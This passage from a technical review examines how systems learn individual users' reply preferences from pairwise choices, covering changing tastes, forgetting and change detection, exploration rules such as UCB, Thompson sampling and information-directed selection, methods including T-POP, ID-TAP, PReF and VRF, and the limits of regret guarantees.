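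A small neural network can learn nonlinear preferences, such as a liking for moderate warmth, which a weighted sum can't represent unless the designer adds a squared term. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses a network of about 100,000 parameters to select among replies from frozen models, and it runs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Its inputs are a reply's embedding, eight preferences that the user stated in a survey, and 32 numbers that it learns for each user. The network's size is reasonable because all users share the other parameters.

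### How much tastes change

Except for the gradient step, these learners become more certain with every informative choice, which is a mistake if the user's taste is changing. Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022) point out in *BAM* that ordinary Bayesian updating adapts slowly in that case and can settle confidently on the wrong value.

*POPI* (2025) defends the usual assumption that preferences are stable, arguing that although they evolve, in many applications, such as education and dialogue, they stay consistent over the period that matters. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) offers some support from records of what people engaged with online. Of 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in a category, 77% involved repeated returns to the category, 13% faded and 1% were short bursts. But these are interests in subjects, and preferences about style, such as a liking for short replies, may be more or less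 stable.

*DRACULA* (2026) tested whether people's choices stay stable. Eighteen people who had chosen which steps an AI research assistant should take, such as starting a report with definitions, chose again for four of their own queries five months later. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Individual scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.95. Much of this could be noise, since careless choices can make a fixed taste look as if it has changed, but some people's explanations pointed to real changes. One participant had wanted definitions because they suited the report's readers, but later rejected them because "they already know what a fall is". The participant was now reading the report rather than sharing it, so their taste may have stayed the same while the audience changed.

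### Forgetting at a steady rate

The usual remedy for gradual change is a forgetting factor, γ, slightly below 1. *Algorithms for Non-Stationary Generalized Linear Bandits* (2020) chooses the weights that maximise

Σ γ^(t−1−s) log P(signal s | w) − (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where t is the current round and λ is the precision of the prior. With γ = 0.98, a comparison from 34 rounds ago counts half as much as the latest one. Another option, which Russac, Faury and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting*, analyse alongside exponential weights, is a sliding window that uses only the most recent comparisons.

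Forgetting limits how certain the learner can become. If each comparison adds precision h, the total precision approaches λ + h/(1 − γ). The table shows the result when the learner starts from the standard normal prior and a user with a true brevity weight of 1.5 keeps comparing replies one unit apart. The last column gives the typical number of further comparisons before the estimate changes sign after the user's true weight suddenly becomes −1.5.

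| Forgetting factor | Typical estimate | Standard deviation | Comparisons until the sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 14 |
| 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 69 |
| 1 (no forgetting), after 200 comparisons | 1.45 | 0.18 | 200 |

Faster forgetting makes the estimate less certain and pulls it further towards zero, because the evidence fades while the prior doesn't. If someone who makes five choices a day completely reverses their preference, a factor of 0.99 means they get the wrong length for about two weeks. A factor of 0.95 cuts that to under three days, but makes the estimate much less certain whenever the preference is stable. Most of the evidence suggests that lasting preferences change slowly, so 0.99 looks like the more sensible starting point.

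A closely related method assumes that the true weights take a small random step each turn, so the learner adds a fixed amount to every weight's variance before each update. Adding 0.002 per turn caps the standard deviation at about 0.34 in the same example, almost the same as with a forgetting factor of 0.98. The random step can also grow with elapsed time, so that a month away from the system raises the uncertainty even though the user made no choices.

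Both methods need to limit the uncertainty about qualities that rarely come up. If the learner multiplies the precision by 0.98 each turn, 200 turns without any evidence about formality raise the variance of that weight from 1 to 57, and the next choice that involves formality will move the weight much too far. Lee and Oh (2026) avoid this in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* by replacing the precision matrix Λ with γΛ + (1 − γ)λI, where I is the identity matrix, before adding the new evidence. The uncertainty then never exceeds that of the prior. Their update is also one-pass, so storage and computation per turn don't grow with the history.

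### Detecting a sudden change

Steady forgetting adapts slowly to an abrupt change because it keeps averaging old choices with new ones. A faster approach compares two explanations of recent choices, that the old weights still hold or that the user has changed. If the user has changed, the learner should start again from the prior.

Suppose a long record puts the brevity weight at 1.5, so the user chooses the longer reply with probability 0.18. Three such choices in a row are about 31 times as probable if the weight is learned afresh as they are under the old weight, and five in a row are about 470 times as probable. If tastes change about once in 200 comparisons, the odds that they changed just before the run are about 0.16 to 1 after three choices and 2.4 to 1 after five. Three are too few to act on, since an unchanged user will also produce such a run about once in 200 comparisons, but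 five make a change the likelier explanation. A forgetting factor of 0.98 takes 34 comparisons just to halve the weight of the old evidence.

*A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) describes a general form of this approach. The learner keeps a separate posterior for each hypothesis about, for example, how long ago the last change happened. It then averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each hypothesis by how well it has predicted the data. Storing fifty hypotheses about one user would take less than 10 KB.

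Starting again from the prior discards too much if only one preference has changed. A user who begins to want longer replies has probably not changed their mind about formality. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy therefore restore uncertainty only in the direction of the mistake. When the prediction error is larger than the user's recent average, they add a term proportional to (error)²·ggᵀ to the covariance matrix, where g is the network's internal description of the reply. For a weighted sum, zzᵀ replaces ggᵀ. They cap the uncertainty at its starting level.

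In a test on PRISM, all the ratings of half the users were reversed after initial training. The method's selections then earned an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.616 for the same learner without the added uncertainty and 0.601 for one that never explored. Sliding-window methods earned 0.544 to 0.560, and random selection earned 0.542. When no ratings were reversed, the method did about as well as the learner that never explored (0.681 compared with 0.684).

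These results are good evidence against forgetting everything learned about every user, but weaker evidence for forgetting one preference at a time. The reversal changed all of the affected users' preferences, including any preference for accuracy, and none of the other users'. The figures also come from ten passes through the same interactions. After one pass, which is closer to real use, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy found no significant advantage over the non-exploring learner when half the users had changed, and a small disadvantage when a quarter had.

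Their error average gives 70% of its weight to the latest interaction, which is reasonable for ratings from 1 to 100. With either-or choices, it would react to every mistake, and our user makes one in 18% of comparisons. A system that learns from comparisons needs to average over more of them before it detects a change.

### A new task or a new taste

A user who chooses the longer reply five times may only have switched from writing emails to asking for explanations. *CUPID* (2025), a benchmark for inferring preferences from past conversations, is designed around such changes of context. Each simulated user has different preferences tied to particular people, tools or activities, and the opening request names the relevant one. A learner that ignored it would treat each change of context as a sudden change in taste.

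The next comparison on the old task gives the best evidence of whether the user's general taste has changed or only the task. Suppose the five surprising choices were all about explanations, and the user now compares two emails. If their general taste has changed, a weight estimated afresh from those five choices gives a probability of 0.24 that they choose the shorter email. If only the task has changed, the old weight still applies to emails, and the probability is 0.82. Choosing the shorter email multiplies the odds in favour of a change of task by about 3.5. Until the user returns to emails, the system can apply the new weight to explanations and leave the email weight unchanged.

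When the system can't identify the task, it can keep recent changes separate from the lasting weights. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model frozen and stores two vectors per user, which it adds together to decide which remembered preferences to put in the prompt. The long-term vector persists across sessions, while the short-term one fades from turn to turn and resets to zero when a session ends. After each user message, the system updates both vectors with one gradient step. It takes a smaller step when the message moves to a new topic, because the user's satisfaction is then less clear, and when something other than the choice of remembered preferences probably caused the reaction. Without the second adjustment, the vectors grew far too large and drifted in the wrong direction. With simulated users working on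 mathematics and programming, the full system completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative that wrote notes after each session, but it required less effort from the user.

Recovery is harder when both the user's preferences and the topics change than when only the preferences change. *COPE* (2026) tested both cases by passing each simulated user's learned profile to a different simulated user and continuing the training. When the topics stayed within the range already covered, the personalisation score dipped slightly and soon recovered. When the topics were also new, both personalisation and the completeness of the answers fell before recovering.

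Old tastes can also return, for example when someone who writes grant applications every spring goes back to wanting formal, detailed text. If the system forgot old evidence, it would have to relearn this preference each year. Nassar and colleagues instead let the learner choose which past observations to use, so evidence from last spring can count fully again while evidence from the winter counts for little. The system must keep the old comparisons to do this.

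## Choosing which replies to show the user

The system learns about a user only from their choices between the replies it shows. Two replies that it expects the user to like are often so similar that the choice between them reveals little. A choice between two very different replies reveals more, but the user may have to read a poor one. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They sampled sixteen answers to a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

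They find such pairs by training 100 small networks on the same choices, then show the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. Their method matched standard training on 200,000 simulated choices while using fewer than 20,000. Part of this gain comes from updating the model as choices arrive. The method trains one model for everybody, but selecting pairs by uncertainty also works for a single user.

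### The uncertainty of a pair

The difference in reward between two replies is w·z, where z is the difference between their quality scores. The posterior for w has precision Λ, so the inverse matrix Λ⁻¹ holds the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair of weights. The variance of w·z is the sum of zᵢzⱼ times the covariance of weights i and j, over all i and j, which equals zᵀΛ⁻¹z. The uncertainty of the pair is the square root of this:

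u(z) = √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z).

After ten choices of the shorter reply, the brevity weight is 1.63 with a variance of 0.42, and the warmth weight is 0 with a variance of 1. A pair that differs by one unit of brevity therefore has an uncertainty of √0.42, or 0.65, and a pair that differs by one unit of warmth has an uncertainty of 1. The system should next show the user a pair that differs in warmth, because that pair has the higher uncertainty.

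The brief reply A and the warm reply B differ in both qualities, and the uncertainty for this pair is even higher, at 1.19. But the system already predicts that brevity will decide the choice, and a predictable choice adds little precision. Multiplying u² by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the user picks a given reply, accounts for this and gives a rough measure of the expected information.

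| The two replies differ in | Uncertainty, u | Chance of the likelier choice | Information, p(1 − p)u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Warmth | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Brevity one way, warmth the other | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.19 |

The information from a comparison depends only on how the replies differ, not on how good they are. Suppose reply E is both brief and warm, so it is worth 2.0 to our user. Comparing A with E gives the system exactly as much information about warmth as comparing B with C, the reply that is neither brief nor warm. But A and E are worth 1.5 and 2.0, while B and C are worth 0.5 and 0. The system can often avoid showing poor replies by varying only the quality it is uncertain about and keeping the others at the level the user likes.

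A comparison is useful only if the user's choice could change what the system shows later. One comparison on warmth moves the warmth weight to about 0.40 or −0.40, so the system can then add or omit the friendly word accordingly. This raises the reward of each later reply by about 0.2 on average, compared with guessing. Another comparison on brevity would gain nothing, because even if the user picked the longer reply, the brevity weight would fall only to 1.32 and the system would keep writing brief replies.

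### Four rules for choosing

The rules differ most when the system has little data on the user's preferences. Suppose the user has made only two choices, preferring A to B and A to C. The estimated weights are 0.63 for brevity and −0.29 for warmth, although the true warmth weight is 0.5. The frozen model has generated A, B, C and E.

**Greedy choice** means showing the reply with the highest estimated reward. The estimates are 0.63 for A, 0.35 for E, 0 for C and −0.29 for B, so a greedy system shows A, or A and E if it shows two replies.

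**Upper confidence bounds** (UCB) add a bonus for uncertainty to each reply's score, so less familiar replies get a larger bonus. If the bonus is one standard deviation (0.85 for A and 1.35 for E), A scores about 1.5 and E about 1.7, so the system shows E. The bonus shrinks as evidence builds up.

**Thompson sampling** draws one set of weights at random from the posterior and shows the best reply under those weights. Here it would show A 46% of the time, E 31%, C 16% and B 7%. To get a pair, the system can draw twice. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a version that redraws until the second reply differs from the first. *FrankenReport* (2026) also samples from a Bradley-Terry posterior with a Gaussian prior, to learn when a user would want a system to stop refining a draft. Its predictions improved steadily for ten simulated users.

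**Information-directed selection** compares what the system expects to lose by showing a reply with what it expects to learn. One form fixes the best-looking reply as the champion and picks the challenger with the lowest ratio of squared predicted loss to information. Squaring the loss means that a challenger with twice the predicted loss must be four times as informative. With A as the champion, the ratios are:

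| Challenger | Predicted loss | Information | Loss² / information |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (brief and warm) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| C (neither) | 0.63 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| B (warm, not brief) | 0.92 | 0.27 | 3.1 |

The system would learn most from B, but B's predicted loss is too large, so it chooses E. A rule that ignored reward, such as the InfoMax rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, would compare E with C, because they differ in both uncertain qualities. Ignoring reward can make sense during a setup phase when only the final result counts, as in the dinner system by Pădurean and colleagues, but it is a poor way to choose replies for every email.

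In this example, the greedy pair and the information-directed pair are the same. A system that must show two different replies explores to some extent even if it wasn't designed to. This may be why Puech and colleagues found that looking ahead barely beat greedy choice, although Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by selecting questions than by asking random ones.

Puech and colleagues measure strong regret, which adds up the losses on both displayed replies. By this measure, even a system that knows the user perfectly loses the gap between the best and second-best reply every time it shows two. For our user, showing E with A loses 0.5 per round indefinitely, so the system should switch to single replies once comparisons stop changing what it shows.

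### When only one reply is shown

Greedy choice can get stuck when the system shows a single reply. Suppose our user rates each reply and the system already knows their standards. It keeps showing A and gradually learns from the ratings that the true brevity weight is 1.5. Because the brevity and warmth weights are slightly correlated in the posterior, the warmth estimate rises too, but only from −0.29 to −0.14. The system therefore never tries E and loses 0.5 in reward on every reply.

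UCB and Thompson sampling both avoid this because they sometimes show E before the estimates favour it. Information-directed selection can also rank single replies if the system gets a rating for each one, but rules that choose a challenger need a pair of replies.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization*, tested single replies on 2,000 questions. For each question, the system picked one of up to ten ready-made answers in styles such as concise or uplifting, and received a constructed reward between −1 and 1. With ten candidates, the average regret per user was 2,817 for random picks, 1,572 for UCB and 1,561 for Thompson sampling. UCB and Thompson sampling both assumed that the reward was a weighted sum. They performed almost equally well, but the number of candidates made a large difference. With only two candidates, Thompson sampling's regret was 2,561.

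Their own method had a regret of 1,207. It estimates a reply's reward from the ratings of the most similar earlier replies, and adds a bonus that is larger when those replies are few or not very similar. The constructed tastes favour a method like this, though, because half of the users liked replies that were both verbose and uplifting but disliked replies that were only one of the two. No weighted sum of those qualities can represent that preference, but real tastes are probably easier to represent that way.

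*PREFER* (2026), which personalises summaries of reviews, also learned from numerical feedback, in runs of 100 rounds. Its two strongest methods kept explicit weights on aspects of the reviews. One used Thompson sampling, and the other used a different update rule without sampling and did slightly better. Here too, the representation of the user seems to have mattered more than the exploration rule.

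A system that shows one reply can also ask the user a direct question. In *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection*, Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025) let the system ask about key terms such as "humorous tone". It looks for a direction in which the remaining replies hardly vary, asks about the key term closest to that direction, and drops replies whose predicted reward is too far below the best. When the replies are all alike in some quality, rating them can't reveal whether the user likes it, but the user's answers can.

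In simulations of 1,000 rounds on four devices, this method's total regret was 39, compared with 238 for the next best. The comparison favours this method because it pooled data from all four devices, while the others learned separately on each one. At five ratings a day, one person would need more than six months to supply 1,000.

### T-POP: exploring word by word

The rules so far choose among finished replies. T-POP (Qu et al., ICML 2026) applies the UCB idea while the model is still generating a reply. Each round has five steps.

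1. The frozen model starts two replies to the prompt. At each position it proposes its 40 most probable next tokens for each reply, and T-POP merges the two lists.
2. For the first reply, T-POP takes the token v with the highest value of π(v) + ω·r(v). Here π(v) is the frozen model's probability for the token, r(v) is the learned reward of the text so far with v added, and ω sets the strength of the steering.
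3. For the second reply, it adds a bonus, ω·ν·u(v), where u(v) is the uncertainty of the difference between the two replies and ν sets how much to explore.
4. The user reads both finished replies and picks one.
5. T-POP refits the reward to all the choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry model with a penalty on large parameters.

The reward comes from a small neural network that reads an embedding of the text. To calculate the uncertainty, T-POP uses the gradient of the reward, ∇r, which lists how much the reward would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly:

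u(v) = √(gᵀV⁻¹g), where g = ∇r(second reply with v) − ∇r(first reply).

For a weighted sum, the parameters are the user weights and the gradient is the list of quality scores. The bonus is then √(zᵀV⁻¹z), the uncertainty of a pair derived above. The matrix V takes the place of Λ. It also grows as T-POP shows more pairs, but it counts every comparison in full, however predictable the choice was. Qu and colleagues keep only the diagonal of V to save memory. This ignores the correlations between parameters, which the Bayesian learner used to infer which of two qualities explained a choice.

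Once the system has learned enough, it can freeze the reward and write only the first, greedy reply.

#### How well T-POP works

Qu and colleagues tested T-POP on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using four sets of questions. GPT-4o simulated a user with one of four attributes (creative, verbose, concise or uplifting) and made 100 choices according to that attribute. A separate reward model then scored the replies.

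The scores were 14.7% higher on average than those of Amulet, a method that steers each token towards a preference stated in advance. The gain varied by model: 28.0% for Qwen2, 19.9% for Mistral and about 0.5% for Llama.

The scores rose steeply in the first 20 rounds and peaked after 40 to 60. They then stayed level or fell slightly, which Qu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. For concise replies from Llama on one set of questions, the score was 0.39 without personalisation, 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end. Amulet scored 0.67 on the same test without any choices.

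The uncertainty bonus clearly helped. After 20 rounds, the score was 0.64 with the bonus, 0.51 when the second reply was a random sample from the unsteered model, and 0.57 when the second reply was sampled at a high temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely. Variety is therefore more useful when it targets the reward model's uncertainty than when it is random.

The strength of the steering, ω, also matters. The score rose sharply when ω went from 0 to 0.1, peaked at 1.0 and fell at 2.0 and 5.0. When ω is too high, T-POP picks tokens to which the network assigns a high reward even when they make the text worse.

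#### The test with flipped choices

To imitate careless users, Qu and colleagues reversed some of GPT-4o's choices at random.

| Share of choices reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.656 |
| 30% | 0.649 |
| 50% | 0.610 |
| 70% | 0.553 |
| 90% | 0.493 |
| Untrained reward model | 0.451 |

They conclude that T-POP tolerates moderate noise, but the lower half of the table is hard to explain. Reversing half of the choices at random removes all information about the user, yet the score was still 0.610, which preserves 78% of the improvement over the untrained reward model. With 90% of the choices reversed, a system that learned from them should write the opposite of what the user wants, but it still scored higher than the untrained model. Much of the improvement in this test must therefore come from something other than the user's taste, perhaps a general effect of steering with a trained network.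 Giving each user someone else's reward network, as in the swap test of *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, would help to separate the two.

#### Stating the preference instead

The simplest alternative is to write the preference in the prompt, for example "Your answer should be concise as much as possible". GPT-4o judged T-POP's replies better than the unguided model's 94.2% of the time on average, compared with 88.6% for replies to a prompt that stated the preference. For concise replies, the two methods were level at about 88%. On Qwen2, prompting had the higher win rate, at 91.0% against 89.9%. It also had the higher win rate in five of the 36 combinations of model, attribute and question set.

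The comparison puts T-POP at a disadvantage, because the prompt states the preference that T-POP has to learn. The result also depends on the judge. In one test, the two methods were almost level with GPT-4o as the judge (97.4% for T-POP and 97.0% for the prompt), but far apart with DeepSeek-V3.2 (98.2% and 73.4%). Still, a user who knows that they want short replies can say so. Learning from comparisons is most useful for tastes that people can't easily put into words, and single attributes such as "concise" don't test that.

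T-POP is also slow. It took 23.26 seconds per query, compared with 11.25 for Amulet, because it must embed and score many possible continuations at every token. The reward network can retrain in the background while the user reads, but the scoring has to happen while the reply is being generated. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many models accessed through an API don't provide.

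### ID-TAP: choosing an informative challenger

*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-TAP, which works with a model used through an API because it chooses among whole instructions instead of tokens. Before the first query, a language model reads the user's history and writes 400 personas, each a slightly different description of the user's style and interests. Because it needs this history, ID-TAP doesn't solve the cold-start problem.

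For each query, the system makes ten comparisons.

1. A small neural network scores all 400 personas for this query, and the highest-scoring one becomes the champion.
2. For each other persona, the system divides the square of the predicted loss by the expected information, and the persona with the lowest ratio becomes the challenger.
3. The frozen model writes one reply with each persona, and the user picks one.
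4. The system updates the network and a separate record of wins.

After the tenth comparison, the highest-scoring persona writes the final reply.

The system calculates the expected information using a simple Bradley-Terry model, which gives each persona a strength. It converts these strengths into a probability distribution over the personas and calculates its entropy, which is high when no persona stands out. It then simulates both possible outcomes for each of the 399 challengers, re-estimates the strengths, and calculates how far the entropy would fall on average. This takes 798 small calculations per comparison. With 100 personas, these calculations and the other updates took 0.07 to 0.57 seconds, and a complete round took about one to three seconds.

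The network keeps learning from one query to the next, and the record of wins for a new query starts with results from similar earlier queries. Together, these earlier results count for no more than one past query.

#### Results with simulated users

Across seven datasets, ID-TAP's final replies beat replies written from the user's history without a persona 83.6% of the time on average. The next best method, double Thompson sampling on the same personas, won 79.3% of the time, and a UCB method won 78.9%. Averaged over five of the datasets, ID-TAP had the highest win rate after about four comparisons.

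This may be partly because the other rules kept choosing the same challengers. On a dataset of news headlines, the UCB and Thompson methods tried a new challenger in about a quarter of rounds, while ID-TAP did so in 74%. With 400 options and only ten comparisons, testing the same few personas repeatedly leaves most of the list unexplored.

Mao and colleagues tested the system on simulated users rather than people, basing each one on a reference text, such as a headline or product review that the real person had written. For the win rates, a language model read the reference and picked the reply that better matched it. The win rates therefore measure how well the system imitates someone's writing, which may differ from what that person would like to read.

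The four-comparison result came from a different simulator, which scored replies from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the reference. According to its formula, the simulator picks the reply with more overlap with probability σ(difference in overlap). It would pick a reply with 0.1 more overlap only 52.5% of the time, even though 0.1 is a large gap when the average is about 0.2. Four choices this close to random provide almost no information, so it is unclear how they could have produced the lead.

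ID-TAP's most elaborate part, its information-directed choice of challenger, also contributed little. Choosing the challenger at random instead lowered the score by only 0.005 to 0.020, on a scale where the best method for each query gets 1. Collecting the comparisons at random, without a champion, lowered it much more, from 0.783 to 0.615 on one dataset, so most of the benefit appears to come from including the champion. A random challenger did much worse in T-POP, possibly because it came from the unsteered model, whereas in ID-TAP even a random persona describes the right user.

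To make the ten comparisons, the user also has to read up to twenty replies before getting the final one. That might be acceptable for a cover letter, but it is too much reading for a question about descaling a kettle.

### What the regret guarantees assume

Many exploration rules have regret that provably grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. As *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) explains, the average regret per round then shrinks to zero and the system eventually shows only the best option. The proof doesn't establish how many rounds this takes.

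Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) prove in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* that, for a weighted sum of d qualities, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about d√T, which is close to the best possible. If a system can lose at most 1 per round, its regret can never exceed T, so the bound is informative only when d√T is less than T. Taking the bound's unstated constant to be 1, this happens after d² rounds, which is 64 rounds for eight qualities and about a million for an embedding with 1,024 coordinates. Dai and colleagues prove a better rate, about √(dT) for one device, but they assume that the list of replies is fixed and that the key terms cover every direction in which replies can vary.

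Qu and colleagues cite two guarantees for T-POP. The first, from *Neural Dueling Bandits*, assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is smooth in a technical sense. This guarantee applies to the full matrix V, but T-POP uses only the diagonal. The second applies to text written token by token and bounds regret at about L√T, where L is the maximum length. It assumes that the difference in value between two texts doesn't grow when the same words are added to both. T-POP's replies had up to 128 tokens, so by the same calculation this bound becomes informative after 128², or 16,384, comparisons. That would take nine years at five comparisons a day, yet T-POP's scores rose steeply within 20 rounds.

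These proofs also assume that the user's taste stays fixed, and they cover the worst case among all users who satisfy the assumptions. Real users' tastes may be much easier to learn, especially if the system starts with a good prior. A rule that is optimal in the long run can still waste early comparisons. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) gives the example of two equally important pairs, one with 100 comparisons so far and the other with 80. The next comparisons should go to the second pair, but a rule based only on the ideal long-run proportions would keep dividing them equally.

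The results of Ma and colleagues show that a regret bound can be a poor guide to practical speed. Their method doesn't assume that the reward is a weighted sum, only that similar replies have similar rewards. In the most favourable case they consider, with many candidates, halving the average regret in their bound takes 2^(d+1) times as many rounds, where d is the number of coordinates describing a reply. That is 512 times as many for eight qualities and about 10⁷⁷ times as many for the 256-coordinate embedding in their experiment. The bound is much better if the replies vary in only a few directions, and Ma and colleagues prove a version for that case. Linear methods need only four times as many rounds to halve their bound, provided that the reward is a weighted sum. In the experiment the reward wasn't a weighted sum, and Ma and colleagues' method had the lowest regret despite its far slower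 bound.

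## Using what other users have chosen

Records of earlier users can supply two things that a new user's first few choices can't. One is a set of dimensions along which people's tastes differ, which can replace or extend a designer's list of qualities. The other is a starting estimate of the user weights, so that the first replies suit the kind of person who tends to use the system. A designer can use either alone, by estimating starting weights for a good handwritten list of qualities or by learning the dimensions and starting every new user's weights at zero.

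### Finding dimensions in a table of choices

Shenfeld and colleagues learn the dimensions with a method called PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization). It starts from a table with one row per user and one column per pair of replies. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first reply of the pair and 0 if they preferred the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a 1 for user i and pair m is

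P(i, m) = σ(wᵢ·zₘ),

where wᵢ holds the user's weights and zₘ holds the differences between the two replies' scores. A large table therefore comes from far fewer numbers. In one dataset, GPT-4o played 84 users who each judged the same 100 pairs, which makes 8,400 entries. With eight dimensions, the model accounts for them with 8 × (84 + 100), or 1,472, numbers.

PReF has to estimate both the scores and the weights. If the scores were known, finding the weights would be ordinary logistic regression. But the formula multiplies the two unknowns together, so the fitting problem has many false optima, and PReF looks for a good starting point before it begins fitting.

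1. It applies singular value decomposition to the table. This standard technique finds one number per user and one number per pair whose products reproduce as much of the table as possible, then does the same for what is left over, and so on. PReF keeps the strongest few patterns, and each becomes a dimension.
2. It trains a small language model to predict each pair's numbers from the text. The system can then score replies that nobody in the table has judged.
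3. It adjusts the scores and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

The decomposition crudely treats each 0 or 1 as a probability, but the third step corrects the result. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random numbers instead, or left out the penalty, accuracy varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

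### Many sets of dimensions fit equally well

The table of choices can't determine a unique set of dimensions. Take the user with weights of 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth. A system could replace these two qualities with "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth", and give this user weights of 1.0 and 0.5. The reward of every reply stays the same:

1.0 × (brevity + warmth) + 0.5 × (brevity − warmth) = 1.5 × brevity + 0.5 × warmth.

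The same conversion works for every other user, so no user's choices can distinguish the two descriptions. In general, multiplying all the scores by any invertible matrix R and all the weights by the transpose of R's inverse changes no prediction. The penalty on large weights keeps the numbers from growing too large, but it doesn't determine the directions, because rotating all the dimensions together leaves the length of every user's weight vector unchanged.

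If a designer retrains the scoring model, its dimensions may change meaning, and each user's stored weights are then useless until the system refits them to that user's past choices. A learned dimension may also mix several qualities and have no simple name. To find dimensions that people could interpret, Shenfeld and colleagues took the directions along which the scores varied most and asked GPT-4 to describe the replies at each end. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", closely matched the attributes they had used to build the simulated users. Real users' tastes may not match the directions of greatest variation so closely.

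### How well PReF works

In a test with 40 comparisons per user, PReF's accuracy levelled off beyond about six dimensions. The strength of the patterns in the table also fell sharply at about that number, so a designer may be able to choose the number of dimensions by inspecting the decomposition, without training a model for each option.

PReF also selects its questions by how uncertain each pair is, and 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. A separate reward model for each user needed more than 500 comparisons per person to do equally well, about 25 times as much data as PReF.

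In the test with 28 volunteers, the dimensions came entirely from the 84 simulated users, who each had two of fourteen traits, such as being concise, formal, humorous or rude. To personalise a reply, the system had GPT-4o rewrite its default reply in many random styles and picked the rewrite with the highest reward. After 15 comparisons, the personalised replies beat the default ones 67% of the time.

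Dimensions from simulated users did work for people, which is encouraging. But the volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT, and the average doesn't show that some preferred the personalised reply almost every time while another group was close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the small set of attributes may have contained nothing that mattered to the second group.

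The other main test of PReF used PRISM, whose participants had each written their own instructions for how a chatbot should behave. Replies that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised replies 61.9% of the time. PReF's replies beat the unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten.

These percentages are based on choices made by language models, not by the participants. The original PRISM data has no overlap between users and prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o read the participants' profiles and choose on their behalf. They collected the choices of 50 simulated participants for each pair, about 110,000 in all, which filled only 3% of the table. A language model also judged the final replies, so PReF could learn which replies such a judge tends to choose in general as well as which it would choose for each participant. An ordinary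 reward model with no personalisation had a win rate around 10% below PReF's. That would be roughly 67% to 70%, which is already higher than the win rate for the participants' own instructions, so part of PReF's lead over those instructions probably has nothing to do with individual taste.

### Inferring the weights in one pass

PReF refits a new user's weights after each answer. A language model can instead read all the user's past choices and output the weights directly. Shenfeld and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind, VPL, on the 84 simulated users. After five answers, VPL scored 78% and PReF 77%, but after 20 answers, VPL scored 80% and PReF 85%.

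*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) improves on this approach by inferring the weights together with their uncertainty. Its method, VRF, turns each past comparison into a Gaussian estimate of the user's position in a shared space of tastes, then combines the estimates, weighting each by its precision. If one comparison puts the user at 1.0 with a precision of 4 and another puts them at 2.0 with a precision of 1, the combined estimate is 1.2 with a precision of 5.

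In the reported experiments, the shared space also contains 8 to 12 reference tastes, each with its own Gaussian and reward function. The closer a user's Gaussian is to a reference taste's in both position and width, the more weight that taste's reward function gets. The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so the system can't represent a preference for short replies as a negative weight on a taste for long ones, and it needs a separate reference taste for each.

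During training, VRF also makes its predictions less confident when the reward functions that matter to a user give conflicting results for a pair. This made its probabilities better calibrated. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a reward model that ignored who the user was.

The gain in accuracy depends heavily on the data. On PersonalLLM, a dataset with 2,000 invented users, VRF predicted 95.1% of new users' choices in the version with the most varied tastes, compared with 90.5% for the unpersonalised model. In that version, nearly every user follows one of ten existing reward models, which suits a method built on a handful of reference tastes. On PRISM, which contains real people's ratings, the figures for new users were 61.6% and 60.2%. The gain was small, though these users had supplied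 only nine or ten comparisons each.

VRF takes 0.6 milliseconds to compute a user's weights once the language model has read the past comparisons, while PReF and similar methods take 83 to 114. Lee and colleagues calculate that this would save more than a day of computing for a million users. The saving per user is about a tenth of a second, which makes no difference to someone waiting for a reply.

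The older methods did badly with new users. On the same version of PersonalLLM, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for users whose data had helped train it, but only 81.1% for new users with nine comparisons each. The unpersonalised model did better with new users than PReF and the three other personalised methods. PReF's dimensions must have been good, given how well they worked for the first group. A likely cause of its poor results with new users is that its penalty pulls their weights towards zero, which amounts to assuming that they don't care about anything, including the things that nearly everyone likes.

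### What a good starting estimate contains

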